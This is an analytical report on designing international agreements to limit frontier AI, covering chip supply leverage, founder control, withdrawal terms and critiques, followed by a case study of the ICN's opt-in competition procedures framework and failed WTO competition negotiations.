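Chips matter most, because so few companies can make them. In a post on countries outside its proposed treaty, MIRI describes a supply chain of mostly American designers, one Taiwanese manufacturer, one Dutch maker of the essential printing machines, and three Korean and American memory suppliers. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each controlled item has between six and 59 manufacturers. Chips also wear out and become outdated, so a country has to keep buying them. Access is therefore a benefit that members would lose by leaving.

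Refusing to sell chips is harder than the supply chain suggests. NDTV reports that Chinese companies remotely rent the best American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Huawei has bid to build AI data centers for Egypt's government, and Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. Beijing can also retaliate by restricting the rare earths used in missiles and drones. The American government isn't fully committed to refusing either, since President Trump has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A government in Egypt's position can use each supplier's offer to bargain with the other, so it need not accept strict conditions from either.

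Most of these leaks would shrink if China were a founder, because Huawei would then be subject to the same export rule as Nvidia. MIRI argues that a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce the best AI hardware. Amodei's coalition would have less leverage over holdouts, because the country with the strongest motive to supply them would be outside it. But democracies that already cooperate on export controls could start sooner than the United States and China could agree on a treaty.

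Buyers would also worry about who controls the chips after delivery. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would disable chips unless several members kept renewing their approval, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, though their draft requires neither. Such devices would make a promise to obey the rules more believable, but a government that feared American pressure might choose a slower Huawei chip over an American one that foreigners could turn off.

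Access to the models themselves is a weaker inducement, because Moonshot and other companies give away good models. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models in mid-2025 that had used more computation than their ceiling would allow, and they concede that nobody can stop people from using those already released. The best closed models are still ahead, so access to them would be useful to a bank or an army. But if members froze their models while outsiders improved the free ones, that advantage would keep shrinking. Founders could preserve it only by denying outsiders the chips, so this inducement depends on the previous one.

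Shared benefits might matter most to poorer countries. MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, with technical help and cost-sharing from richer members. It expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies, and it would have the United States and China bear the early burden. Founders could keep a promise to pay for inspectors, since governments routinely do that. A promise of cheap computing is harder to keep because private companies own most of the clusters, so a government would have to buy time on them or compel the companies to provide it. Joining countries would benefit from asking for a stated number of chip-hours a year, funded from a stated budget.

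Founders can offer later members a voice in the rules without spending money, and they can be sure of delivering it, but each seat they give away slows decisions. Scher and colleagues would let the council expand or invite selected members into its discussions. They expect states with special leverage to bargain for seats. The Netherlands and South Korea could do so because the coalition needs their exports. Most African and Latin American governments could not, so seats would depend on bargaining power, regardless of how many people the rules affected.

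Import limits, like Nordhaus's tariffs, look more credible than a refusal to sell. MIRI recommends that members bar AI services from companies in non-member countries, which could otherwise undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring. Members' companies would lobby for such a ban. The European Union already bars AI systems that violate its AI Act from its market. But a ban on services would not stop customers from downloading a free model and running it on their own computers.

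Trade limits can also discourage countries from joining an agreement while it has few members. If only three countries held Trager's certificate, each would have to restrict its AI trade with the rest of the world, and few governments would want to be the fourth. With 150 certified countries, a country would lose far more trade by staying out than by joining. A firm that sells mainly to members would probably press its government to get certified, while one with customers elsewhere would probably resist, and MIRI warns that such resistance could spread from country to country. This kind of agreement would need a large market, ideally the United States or China, among its first members.

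### Who may change the rules after a state has joined?

The best argument for letting a few founders run an agreement is that they can change its rules quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer that obeyed the 10^24 ceiling could, after three years, train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. A treaty that required dozens of parliaments to ratify every change could not keep up. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both founders approved it.

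A joining state would have to accept today's ceiling and any lower one that Washington and Beijing later agreed on, with no vote of its own. If it objected, it could leave only after giving up its large chip clusters. Few governments with ambitions in AI would sign such a treaty. India, France or the United Arab Emirates might well refuse even if they could accept its present limits. A country with no such ambitions would risk less, and the founders' control might even reassure it that someone would act in a crisis.

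No agreement like this exists, so nobody can measure how many states founder control would deter. But most of the speed benefit comes from quick changes to numbers and technical definitions. The draft already separates these from amendments to the treaty's articles, but it gives the two founders the final decision on both. If amendments needed the consent of a wider group, the ceiling could still change within a day, and a new member would have some protection against the founders rewriting its basic duties.

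Scher and colleagues would also give each founder a veto over exceptions to the ceiling, which the technical body could grant for some training runs, such as those for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A reservation would instead let the joining state choose its own exception. More states would join on those terms, but a reservation on the ceiling would let one country build what the others had given up, and a reservation on inspections would prevent the others from checking whether it had done so. The founders could safely be more flexible about timing and paperwork. For example, a country with two data centers and no trained inspectors could have two years to register its chips, provided it accepted the ceiling immediately.

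### How easily should a member be able to leave?

A government may join more readily if it knows it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training computation signed by the NATO countries and China, while some less capable states remain outside it. Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outsider far behind the leaders acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data center. Members need to be free to respond before the data center is ready. The fastest planned construction time for a very large frontier data center is 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier facility in about four months, so Finke uses the shorter time. Most of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos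 and Nau analyzed in 2010 require longer notice, with four months at the 28th percentile. He adds that the notice period would change if members could detect or prevent an outsider's buildup, or if construction became faster.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to destroy its large chip clusters or remove them from its territory. If an outsider started building a data center on the day a member gave notice, Finke's terms would free the member just as the data center opened. The MIRI draft would bind the member for another eight months and leave it with no large clusters to compete with. The draft relies on the coalition to stop the outsider, by force if necessary. Finke's shorter notice period would let a member leave in time to compete if the coalition failed.

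Withdrawal terms therefore depend on who has joined. Finke himself would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Founders could make withdrawal easy while states capable of developing it remained outside, then tighten the terms as those states joined. They would have to write this schedule into the treaty from the start, because otherwise early members would face exit terms they had not agreed to when they joined.

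For a small state, the founders' right to leave may matter more than its own. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. A country that had closed its data centers to join an AI treaty would be badly placed if the United States left four months later. The MIRI draft protects such a country in principle, because a founder that left would have to surrender its chips like any other member. But Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to make work, and it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply.

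Finke also proposes that the whole agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The time limit would make joining less daunting, but a state that joined in the fourth year would be promising only one year of restraint. As Finke points out, developers who expected the cap to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to race. Requiring each new member to stay for a minimum period would prevent such short commitments but would not stop developers from preparing to race.

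### The case against founding by a few

Belfield expects critics to object that his chip agreement, like the nuclear treaty, unfairly divides the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. Large chip importers without strong regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent having to follow rules written elsewhere. The complaint is stronger against the MIRI draft, under which models trained before the treaty could stay in use. American and Chinese companies would keep the best of these models, while a latecomer could not train an equivalent. Kumari, writing from New Delhi, raises the broader worry that American and Chinese decisions will shape AI governance for countries that had little say in them. Some writers call these countries the Global Majority because most of the world's people live there.

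Defenders of a small founding group can reply that the founders would give up the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. That is a good answer to complaints about unequal sacrifice, but a weaker one to a government that objects that foreigners could inspect its universities, lower its limits and authorize force against it while it had no vote. Such a government might want the treaty to exist and still refuse to sign it.

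Other critics object to founding a coalition against a named rival. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He thinks the language may also put off allies. He cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, though he notes that it did not cover political leaders. He would start from what every country stands to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their Cold War arms talks.

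The first official reactions from China and the United States were negative. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China dismissed the September proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. That fits Falcucci's prediction. But Trump also rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and softer language about China would not have changed his mind.

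Belfield has a reply to the charge of hostility. He wrote in 2024 that American export controls already cut China off from the most advanced chips, and that an agreement with published conditions would at least offer it a way to regain access. This argument works better for his plan than for Amodei's, because China could conceivably meet a test of how it supervises developers, while a test of political freedom would require a different kind of government. Founders who want China to join eventually should not combine the two tests.

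Much of the disagreement is about how much advantage a lead in AI gives. Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If he is right, democracies would be reckless to share chips with China before it had changed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The two countries' public models are currently months apart, so the three-year comparison does not settle the question. Democracies would risk less by bringing China in at the start if a lead of a few months gives little advantage.

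Some researchers would avoid a small founding group. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Villalobos and Maas for a framework convention, in which many states first agree on general aims and then negotiate detailed protocols. More governments would help write the rules, but the first text would probably be vague. Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the protocols in advance, with deadlines. Others doubt that any new treaty is feasible soon and would strengthen existing bodies instead. Such bodies include the US-led Pax Silica group on chip supply chains and a new AI organization led by China.

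## How did the opt-in framework for competition agencies work, and who joined?

The AI agreements described so far are only proposals, but the CAP has been running since 2019 and has dated public lists of its participants. It covers procedure, meaning how an agency treats the companies it investigates.

Companies care about this because agencies differ widely. *ICN Due Process Initiatives Over the Decades* (2021), by James Rill and Jana Seidl, lawyers at the American firm Baker Botts, describes companies that face cases abroad without a written charge, proper access to the agency's records, a chance to respond or any way to appeal. The number of jurisdictions with competition regimes rose from around 20 at the start of the 1990s to more than 130, so many agencies are fairly new to the work.

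### The network and its first two frameworks

The ICN began with 15 agencies and had 138 from 125 jurisdictions by April 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Multilateral Framework on Procedures Approved by the International Competition Network* (2019). Membership is voluntary and requires very little, as Paul O'Brien, a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission who helped lead the ICN's work on implementation, explains in *ICN's Framework for Competition Agency Procedures, Part 1* (2019). The network cannot make rules. Its members agree on recommendations by consensus, and each agency decides whether to follow them. Agencies do not have to register their acceptance, and nobody regularly checks every member's practices.

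In an opt-in framework, an agency also has to sign up by name. The ICN already had two such frameworks, one for reviewing mergers and one for investigating cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up markets. An agency joins by naming a contact person for the other participants. Each framework also sets out basic principles for how the contacts deal with each other and what kind of information they may share. The cartel framework covers only non-confidential information.

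These frameworks give members a modest but practical benefit. When two agencies review the same merger, each can look up whom to call, and the list becomes more useful with every agency that joins. The third framework, the CAP, mostly benefits companies, because its participants promise to treat them fairly and to explain publicly how they do so. But the agencies leading the CAP argued in a work plan published by the ICN (2019) that agencies share information more willingly when they understand each other's procedures.

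### An American draft

The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department wrote the first draft of the CAP in consultation with about a dozen other agencies. The division's head, Makan Delrahim, announced it in a June speech, *Fresh Thinking on Procedural Fairness* (2018). His staff had compared the competition chapters of major trade agreements with every relevant guideline from the ICN and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and identified about a dozen core values. Delrahim said almost every agency already recognized these values in some form. He expected the coming talks to adapt the wording to different legal systems and did not want to negotiate the norms themselves.

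Delrahim called the draft "an open rather than a closed instrument", meaning that any competition authority could join. He thought this approach would let negotiators write a strong text quickly while still hearing from others, and that it would then build momentum. He wanted every agency to join, which by his count meant more than 140.

He also had to explain why agencies would keep a promise that nobody could enforce. Drawing on the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, Delrahim said that governments generally comply with international commitments because they fear retaliation, want others to reciprocate, or want to protect their reputation. The first two motives are hard to use here because an agency that learns of an unfair hearing abroad can hardly respond by holding unfair hearings of its own. Delrahim therefore relied on reputation. Officials from different agencies meet often and want each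 other's respect, and journalists and lawyers watch what they do. A public promise gives all these people a standard to hold an agency to. He thought even the choice of whether to join would be an important statement.

In a footnote, Delrahim quoted Guzman's qualification that reputation matters for every kind of promise, but how much it matters depends on the strength of the commitment. By that reasoning, an agency that breaks a non-binding promise loses less reputation than a state that breaks a treaty. Delrahim hoped to partly compensate for this with "meaningful mechanisms" to encourage compliance, though his draft had no binding way to settle disputes.

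Several partner agencies then asked the department to run the arrangement through the ICN to avoid extra administration. O'Brien notes that they could have created a separate body or chosen another international organization. He thinks agencies felt comfortable with a network that they ran themselves, with no standing secretariat or higher authority over it. The ICN's Steering Group approved the CAP unanimously on 3 April 2019, ten months after Delrahim's speech. Business groups, including the International Chamber of Commerce, endorsed it within days, as PYMNTS's *International business groups endorse ICN framework* (2019) reports. Agencies could sign from 1 May, and the framework took effect on 15 May at the ICN's annual conference in Cartagena, Colombia.

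### What a participant agrees to do

Under the text the ICN adopted, an agency joins by sending a registration form to the framework's three co-chairs, who are also participants. It does not have to belong to the ICN. It can leave by writing to the co-chairs, with no notice period. Joining commits only the agency, not the country's courts, legislature or other departments.

Each participant declares that it intends in good faith to follow ten principles, as far as its own laws allow:

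- Treat foreign companies no less favorably than domestic ones.
- Publish the laws and procedural rules that apply, and follow them.
- Tell companies what the investigation is about, and discuss the important issues with them.
- Try to finish within a reasonable time.
- Protect confidential information.
- Keep officials with material conflicts of interest off the case.
- Give notice of the charges, access to the evidence needed for a defense and an opportunity to respond.
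- Let companies use lawyers, and respect legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers secret.
- Put final decisions in writing, with reasons, and publish them.
- Impose no penalty in a contested case unless an independent body, such as a court, can review it.

The wording gives agencies wide discretion. For example, access to evidence is subject to "applicable legal exceptions", and an agency must respect only the privileges its own country's law recognizes. An agency in a country with very weak privilege protections can therefore follow the principle without changing anything.

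Within six months of joining, each participant has to complete a standard form, called a template, explaining how its procedures meet each principle. The ICN publishes the completed forms on its website. If a country's law prevents its agency from applying a principle, the agency can declare a limitation, the CAP's version of a reservation, and explain it in the template. In *ICN's Framework for Competition Agency Procedures, Part 2* (2019), O'Brien suggests that limitations might be worth accepting because they could bring in agencies that fall short of the principles, and other participants might later persuade those agencies to change.

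Participants can also ask each other for a dialogue. Suppose a foreign agency refuses to show an Australian company the evidence against it. The company cannot invoke the CAP itself, so it would have to persuade Australia's regulator to raise the matter. The two agencies would then talk, in general terms and confidentially unless they agreed otherwise. The foreign agency would decide for itself whether to act on the complaint.

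At least once every four years, the participants hold a session at the ICN's annual conference to review how the framework is working. They can propose changes to the principles and report on general trends, but they cannot identify an agency in their reports without its consent.

### Who joined, and when

The CAP gained participants quickly. The European Commission's competition department joined on the first day, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *DG Competition joins the ICN Framework for Competition Agency Procedures (ICN CAP)*. Australia's regulator, the ACCC, reported in *International competition regulators sign new competition framework* that the CAP had more than 60 participants at its launch two weeks later, some from outside the ICN. By August, the ICN (2019) listed 72 participants.

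Then growth almost stopped. There were 73 participants in September 2021, and the ICN (2023) listed 75 in January 2023. Only the agencies of Armenia, Poland and Taiwan had joined since August 2019, and none had left. The other 96% of participants had joined within four months of the CAP's opening.

Just before the launch, O'Brien wrote that more than 20 participants would be a good sign, since the 20 members of the Steering Group had already approved the text. The CAP reached 75. Delrahim wanted every agency in the world to join, and about half did. The 72 participants in August 2019 equaled 52% of the ICN's membership that spring, but the share of ICN members that had joined was slightly lower because some participants did not belong to the network.

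The list includes the agencies of the United States, Japan, India, Brazil, South Africa and 23 of the European Union's 27 member states, as well as those of Guernsey and French Polynesia. But in January 2023 it did not include the agencies of Egypt, Hong Kong or the Philippines, which are all active in the ICN. Egypt's and Hong Kong's agencies helped lead ICN working groups in 2025–26, and the Philippine agency hosted the 2026 annual conference. Unless they have joined since, an agency can stay out of the CAP and still be a respected member of the network, which weakens Delrahim's view that joining is an important statement.

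The slowdown came despite efforts to recruit more agencies. The co-chairs made wide participation the top goal of their first work plan, and they promoted the CAP in newsletters and at international meetings. Mexico's agency also explained the framework to the Dominican Republic's agency as part of an ICN mentoring project, but the Dominican agency was still not on the list in January 2023.

More likely, joining brings few benefits that an agency can't get by staying out. The ICN (2021) rightly argued in the framework's first report that the CAP becomes more useful with each new member, because every template adds to the available information. But anyone can read the templates online. In the ten-state example, each accession encouraged the next only when outsiders could not share the benefits. Only CAP participants get a contact list, the right to request a dialogue and public credit for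 having signed. Agencies that already followed the principles could get that credit by filling in a form, and dozens did so at once. These benefits were probably not enough to persuade an agency that would have had to rewrite its procedures.

O'Brien also worried that opt-in frameworks could create a tiered ICN, with different groups of members following different recommendations. About half the network is in the CAP, so the ICN now formally has two groups. This split has had few practical consequences so far, because the CAP's principles repeat what the ICN already recommended to all members.

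### China, Taiwan and Russia

China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), is the most important absentee, missing from both the 2019 and 2023 lists. In May 2019, a senior Chinese antitrust official said China was considering joining both the ICN and the new frameworks on procedure, according to MLex's *China 'actively considering' joining ICN, other global due-process frameworks* (2019). Once the CAP had 72 participants, however, Reorg's *Urgent need to strengthen international competition rules, SAMR official says* reported that SAMR had so far declined to join, although the United States and the European Union had been trying to persuade it.

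Two competition practitioners told Reorg they thought the obstacle was Taiwan's membership of the ICN. This was speculation, and the Chinese official at the event would not comment. SAMR might equally have disliked some of the principles or the prospect of foreign agencies questioning its cases. But the founders had made the Taiwan problem hard to avoid by opening the CAP to agencies of a "customs territory" as well as national ones. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory, and by January 2023 its Fair Trade Commission had also joined the CAP.

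Russia's agency, the Federal Antimonopoly Service, joined early and took part in the Cartagena session that presented the CAP. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Baltic states' competition authorities called on the ICN's leaders to isolate Russia. The Lithuanian Competition Council (2022) reports that agencies in Poland, the Netherlands and elsewhere supported them. On 2 March the ICN's chair, Andreas Mundt, suspended the Russian agency from the network's activities.

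Mundt's announcement, the *ICN Chair's Statement* (2022), does not mention the CAP, and ten months later the Russian agency was still on the list of participants, as was Ukraine's. The CAP's rules may explain this. Participation is separate from ICN membership, and an agency can end its own participation, but there is no procedure for suspending or expelling one. In practice, the Russian agency could probably do little as a participant while it was unable to attend the ICN conferences where the others met.

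### What changed after agencies joined?

Besides counting participants, O'Brien proposed testing the framework by looking at how well agencies conformed to the principles, how many limitations they declared, how they used the templates and dialogues, and whether any of them changed their procedures.

According to the 2021 report, no agency that had completed a template had declared any limitations. Full compliance is one possible reason, but agencies that would have needed limitations may not have joined, and the drafters had chosen principles that nearly everyone accepted and had worded them loosely. For example, Japan's Fair Trade Commission was a participant by August 2019, 16 months before its rule restricting investigators' access to companies' confidential communications with their lawyers in cartel cases took effect. The CAP allowed this because its principle on privilege follows each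 country's own law.

This is the pattern that Downs and colleagues would predict for an undemanding text.

Agencies did less well with the templates, the only task with a deadline. Nearly all of the 73 agencies participating in September 2021 had joined by August 2019, so their templates were due by February 2020 at the latest. By September 2021, about 65 of the 73 had completed one. The co-chairs found that some answers cited specific rules while others were general, especially on privilege and on how much information investigators may demand. The ICN warns that it does not vouch for the templates' accuracy or completeness.

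Even so, people use the templates. John Pecman, a former head of Canada's Competition Bureau, said they could save lawyers hours of research into foreign procedures. Iceland's authority based a new English-language website on its template. These benefits come from describing existing procedures more clearly, not from changing them.

Costa Rica provides the clearest sign in the report that the framework influenced a legal text. Its agency, already a participant, considered the CAP's principles when it drafted a new by-law, and Mexico's agency suggested using them to align the draft. Sergio López Rodríguez, a former Mexican official, gave this account when he described the mentoring project, but he did not specify which provisions the CAP had altered.

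The Mexican and Japanese examples are weaker. Mexico's agency considered the CAP when it wrote its 2019 guidelines on communications between companies and their lawyers. But a 2016 court precedent had already held that such communications deserved protection in competition cases, so the agency had a strong reason to act anyway. Japan introduced its rule on confidential communications to make its reformed leniency program work. The program reduces fines for companies that help expose a cartel, and Japan expected companies to consult lawyers more often after the reform. Reiko Aoki, a Japanese commissioner, said the reforms brought Japan further into line with the CAP, but the reasons she gave for them were domestic.

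Joining the CAP seems to have required little change from Kenya. Francis Kariuki, the head of its competition authority, observed that the CAP's principles matched rights already in the Kenyan constitution. That would also have made it easy for Kenya to join.

The co-chairs also surveyed the audience at a 2020 meeting of participants. Of those who responded, 76% saw benefits in reading other agencies' templates when developing new procedures, but only 39% had used templates to compare themselves with others or get an overview of their procedures. 48% wanted to learn how to use the templates to assess their own agencies, which had been part of the idea from the start. The report does not give the number of respondents, and people who attend a meeting about the CAP are likely to be more interested in it than other officials.

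All these examples come from a report written partly to recruit new members. The report describes no agency that joined and found the framework useless, and it does not compare participants with agencies that stayed out. It is evidence that the CAP helped some agencies explain or draft their procedures, but not that companies generally got fairer treatment because of it.

### A reputation that few people can check

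Delrahim's argument depends on other people finding out when an agency breaks its promise. The CAP makes that difficult because each agency writes its own template, dialogues are confidential by default, and reviews cannot name anyone without permission. The ICN has a form on its website for requesting a dialogue, but neither the 2021 report nor the ICN's recent accounts of the CAP's work give the number of requests.

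O'Brien anticipated that even a published count of dialogues would be hard to interpret, because a lack of them could mean either that agencies were complying or that they felt awkward about challenging each other. He also noted a tension between the public templates and the private dialogues, and advised participants to choose openness where they could.

Rill and Seidl argued that the next step had to be "compliance rather than promises or aspirations". They suggested that participants might have to certify full compliance by a deadline, or get the others to agree to a permanent limitation. Participants would also have to disclose their dialogues, or at least the outcomes, and the periodic review would include some form of public accountability.

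The deadline would make little difference on paper, since no participant had declared a limitation. Publishing the outcomes of dialogues would matter much more. It would give companies and journalists the information that shapes an agency's reputation, but it would also make joining riskier for an agency with something to hide and perhaps make officials less frank with each other. Nobody knows how many of the 60 or so original participants would have signed on those terms. Rill and Seidl also write from the point of view of companies under investigation, which would benefit from stricter rules without having to apply them.

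Two outside reviews of competition agencies came out before the CAP took effect and could serve as a baseline. Rill and Seidl describe a 2019 assessment in which the American Bar Association's antitrust section rated individual agencies against its own list of best practices. The US Chamber of Commerce had earlier surveyed practitioners on how well agencies followed the ICN's guidance on investigations. Repeating these reviews today could show whether participants have improved more than agencies that never joined, a comparison missing from the 2021 report.

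### The attempt to revive it

By 2025, Germany and the United States were still co-chairs of the CAP, and Poland had replaced Australia as the third. In the work plan for 2025–26, ICN's *Competition Agency Procedures (CAP) Framework*, the co-chairs wrote that it was important for the framework to "be revitalized". Their three-year project, CAP 2.0, asks existing participants to reaffirm their commitment, seeks new participants, and collects practical lessons on problems that agencies face in meeting the principles.

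No rule requires participants to reaffirm, since registration lasts until an agency withdraws. The request suggests that the co-chairs were no longer sure how many of the agencies that signed in 2019 still paid attention to the CAP. Agencies change leaders, and new leaders can easily forget a non-binding promise that carries no regular duties.

ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026) describes the first year's activities, including approaches to current and possible participants, requests to update templates, and a January 2026 webinar on how agencies handle confidential information. The co-chairs then presented a draft report in two sessions at the annual conference in Manila in May. The statement does not give the number of agencies that reaffirmed or joined. The catalogue of publications that the ICN (2026) issued in September does not include the final report, and the only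 CAP report it lists is from 2021.

The project is due to run through 2027. Its first-year plan includes more outreach, more discussion and a written report, but not publishing the results of dialogues or offering participants any new benefit that outsiders would not get.

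## What happened when competition law sought deeper or binding commitments?

Agencies that joined the CAP mostly promised to do what they already did, and 75 signed. Other attempts at cooperation involved greater commitments. From the 1940s until 2004, governments repeatedly discussed worldwide competition rules that would bind states, but never agreed on any. In 2020, six agencies planned to collect confidential evidence for one another, a narrower but much more demanding commitment than the CAP.

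### From Havana to the WTO

The Havana Charter of 1948 would have created an International Trade Organization. Under one chapter, the organization could have investigated restrictive business practices, such as price fixing, and proposed countermeasures, according to *WTO and Competition Policy*, a summary by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The US Congress never approved the charter, so the organization never existed. Countries instead traded under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose members appointed a group of experts on these practices in 1958 but adopted no binding competition code.

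In 1980 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding set of principles on restrictive practices, which CUTS International's *Competition Policy and the WTO* (2017) describes as the first multilateral agreement on competition policy. Developing countries wanted to make the principles binding, but developed countries repeatedly refused. Twenty years later, the two groups had largely switched positions, with developed countries seeking binding rules and developing countries opposing them.

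Two proposals from the 1990s would have started with a limited group of countries. In 1993 a group of scholars published a draft antitrust code in Munich, meant as an optional agreement within the trading system. Members would have had to write its minimum standards into national law, and an international authority could have brought cases in national courts. In 1995 a group of experts advising the European Commission proposed a less ambitious agreement that a few countries experienced in competition law would start and others could join later.

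The World Trade Organization (WTO), which had just succeeded the GATT, took up competition policy at its first ministerial conference, in Singapore in December 1996. Ministers set up a working group to study it but specified that any negotiations would need the members' explicit consensus. Competition became one of four "Singapore issues", along with investment, openness in government purchasing and easier customs procedures.

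### An offer to let countries stay out

The European Union and Japan wanted binding rules on competition, and most developing countries did not want to negotiate any. In December 2000, the EU suggested that members could opt out of both the talks and any final agreement. In October 2001, Stuart Harbinson, the Hong Kong official who chaired the WTO's General Council, proposed a similar plan. Members would study the subject for two years and then state whether they wanted to join the negotiations. Diplomats called this an "opt-out", but it was an opt-in, because a country that did nothing would have stayed out of the negotiations.

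Pruzin (2001) reported that countries that accepted the results would have had to apply them equally to all WTO members, including those that had not signed. An Indian company, for example, could have benefited from fairer procedures in Europe even if India had not signed. In the terms of the ten-state example, the plan offered no membership benefit and imposed no non-member penalty. The United States indicated support for the plan.

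Raghavan (2001) reports in *Africa, LDCs, India reject 'opt-out' and variations on investment talks* that India, the African Group and Tanzania (speaking for the least developed countries) rejected the proposal. Malaysia and Brazil asked questions without committing themselves. A trace of the idea remained in the WTO's *Draft Ministerial Declaration* (2001) of 27 October, which listed "the question of participation" among the matters to clarify. African governments complained that the draft left out the option of only studying the issue further, while the EU's ambassador told the General Council that he had expected an immediate decision on participation, as Pruzin (2001) reported a week later. The paragraph on competition that ministers adopted at Doha in November did not include the phrase "the question of participation".

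Under the Doha text, negotiations would follow the next ministerial conference if members agreed by explicit consensus on how to conduct them. The chairman of the Doha conference added that any member could block talks until it was ready to join that consensus. In the WTO's *Comments on the EC Communication on the Modalities for the Singapore Issues* (2003), twelve developing countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, relied on his statement to reject the EU's assumption that negotiations would begin automatically.

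In July 2003 Frédéric Jenny, the French chairman of the competition working group, described a non-binding alternative. A committee would organize voluntary cooperation and peer reviews of members' policies. No country would have to adopt a competition law, and nobody could bring a dispute. Jenny found some interest in this among both supporters of binding rules and supporters of further study. But some governments asked how they could be sure binding rules would not return "through the back door". *WTO Competition Chairman Gives Three 'Options' for Cancun* (Khor 2003), written for the Third World Network, a group critical of the talks, argued that most developing countries still wanted only more study.

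The conference met in Cancún in September 2003 and collapsed, partly over the Singapore issues. On the last day the EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, offered to drop competition and investment. Six weeks later, the European Commission proposed bringing them back as optional agreements, negotiated in one of two ways. All members could negotiate and then decide separately whether to sign, or a limited group could negotiate alone, as 14 WTO members had done for the 1996 agreement on information technology. *Four Arguments Against a Plurilateral Approach to Singapore Issues in WTO* (Green and Melamed, 2003), a paper for British development charities, lists Brazil, China, Indonesia and, more surprisingly, Canada among the governments that objected when the General Council's new chairman suggested a similar approach in November.

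The fullest refusal came in a joint paper of 12 December 2003 from China, India, Egypt, Kenya and a dozen other delegations, one of which spoke for all the least developed countries (reproduced in Khor 2004, *The Twists and Turns of the Singapore Issues*). They wanted all work on competition to stop, and they opposed letting a smaller group go ahead because this could create "a two-tier system of membership", a worry O'Brien later had about the ICN. According to the WTO, members agreed on 1 August 2004 to negotiate on only one of the four Singapore issues, customs procedures, and dropped the other three, including competition, from the Doha agenda. The competition working group has been inactive since.

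### Why refuse something optional?

A government that expects to gain nothing from an agreement can stay out of it, but the countries that rejected Harbinson's plan also tried to stop others from negotiating. Their reasons make sense only if they doubted that they would remain free to stay out.

A promise in 2001 that the new rules would be optional was hard to believe, partly because of what had happened in the trade round that began in 1986. That round had kept services on a separate track from goods, and Raghavan recalls that developing countries had understood this to leave their options open. By the end of the round, governments had to accept nearly all of the agreements as a single package, including the one on intellectual property, which many of them had not wanted.

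Raghavan also expected lenders and investors to charge more to countries that stayed out, though he was thinking mainly of investment rules and offered no evidence for this. Green and Melamed report that when Vanuatu applied to join the WTO, the United States demanded that it sign an optional agreement on civil aircraft, although Vanuatu neither built nor bought any. Vanuatu refused. They also say that countries joining the WTO late often got worse terms than its founders. China, for example, could not use a rule that lets developing countries subsidize poor farmers. A government that stayed out of the competition talks thus risked having to accept the results later, on terms it had not negotiated.

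The least developed countries also had few trade negotiators and wanted them to work on farm exports. Even an optional negotiation would have taken up time that larger delegations could more easily spare.

WTO rules let reluctant members block even an optional agreement, because adding one requires a consensus that includes members who don't intend to sign it. The EU and Japan could have negotiated outside the WTO, but then they could not have traded concessions on competition for concessions on other goods and services. They would also have lacked enthusiastic support from the United States, which had been lukewarm even while it supported Harbinson's plan. CUTS International's *Trade and Competition Policy* (2023) names the United States alongside the developing countries as a source of resistance.

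### Rival explanations for the failure

Andrew Guzman, whose work on reputation Delrahim used, thinks governments have selfish reasons to resist common rules. Exporting countries would be too lenient on mergers and importing countries too strict. Suppose a merger would raise two companies' profits by $100 million but cost their customers $150 million, leaving the world $50 million worse off. If all the owners and a tenth of the customers live in one country, that country gains $85 million and has a reason to approve the merger. If the cost to customers were only $60 million, the world would gain $40 million, but the countries where the other customers live would lose $54 million and have a reason to block it.

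An agreement could make both groups better off overall, but each would have to give something up. Guzman therefore favors negotiating in the WTO, where a country that loses on competition law can get compensation in another area of trade. In *The Lesson from Intellectual Property*, he finds encouragement in the WTO's agreement on patents and copyright, which many developing countries accepted as part of a larger bargain.

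Bradford (2007), in *International Antitrust Negotiations and the False Hope of the WTO*, doubts that competition laws are biased in this way and offers two other explanations. Sometimes governments expected the drawbacks of an agreement to outweigh its benefits, so they were right to refuse it. At other times they expected to gain but could not tell who would gain most, because a competition law affects companies that merge or form cartels in later years, and nobody can forecast which ones will. If governments don't know who the winners will be, they can't work out who should compensate whom, and each has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

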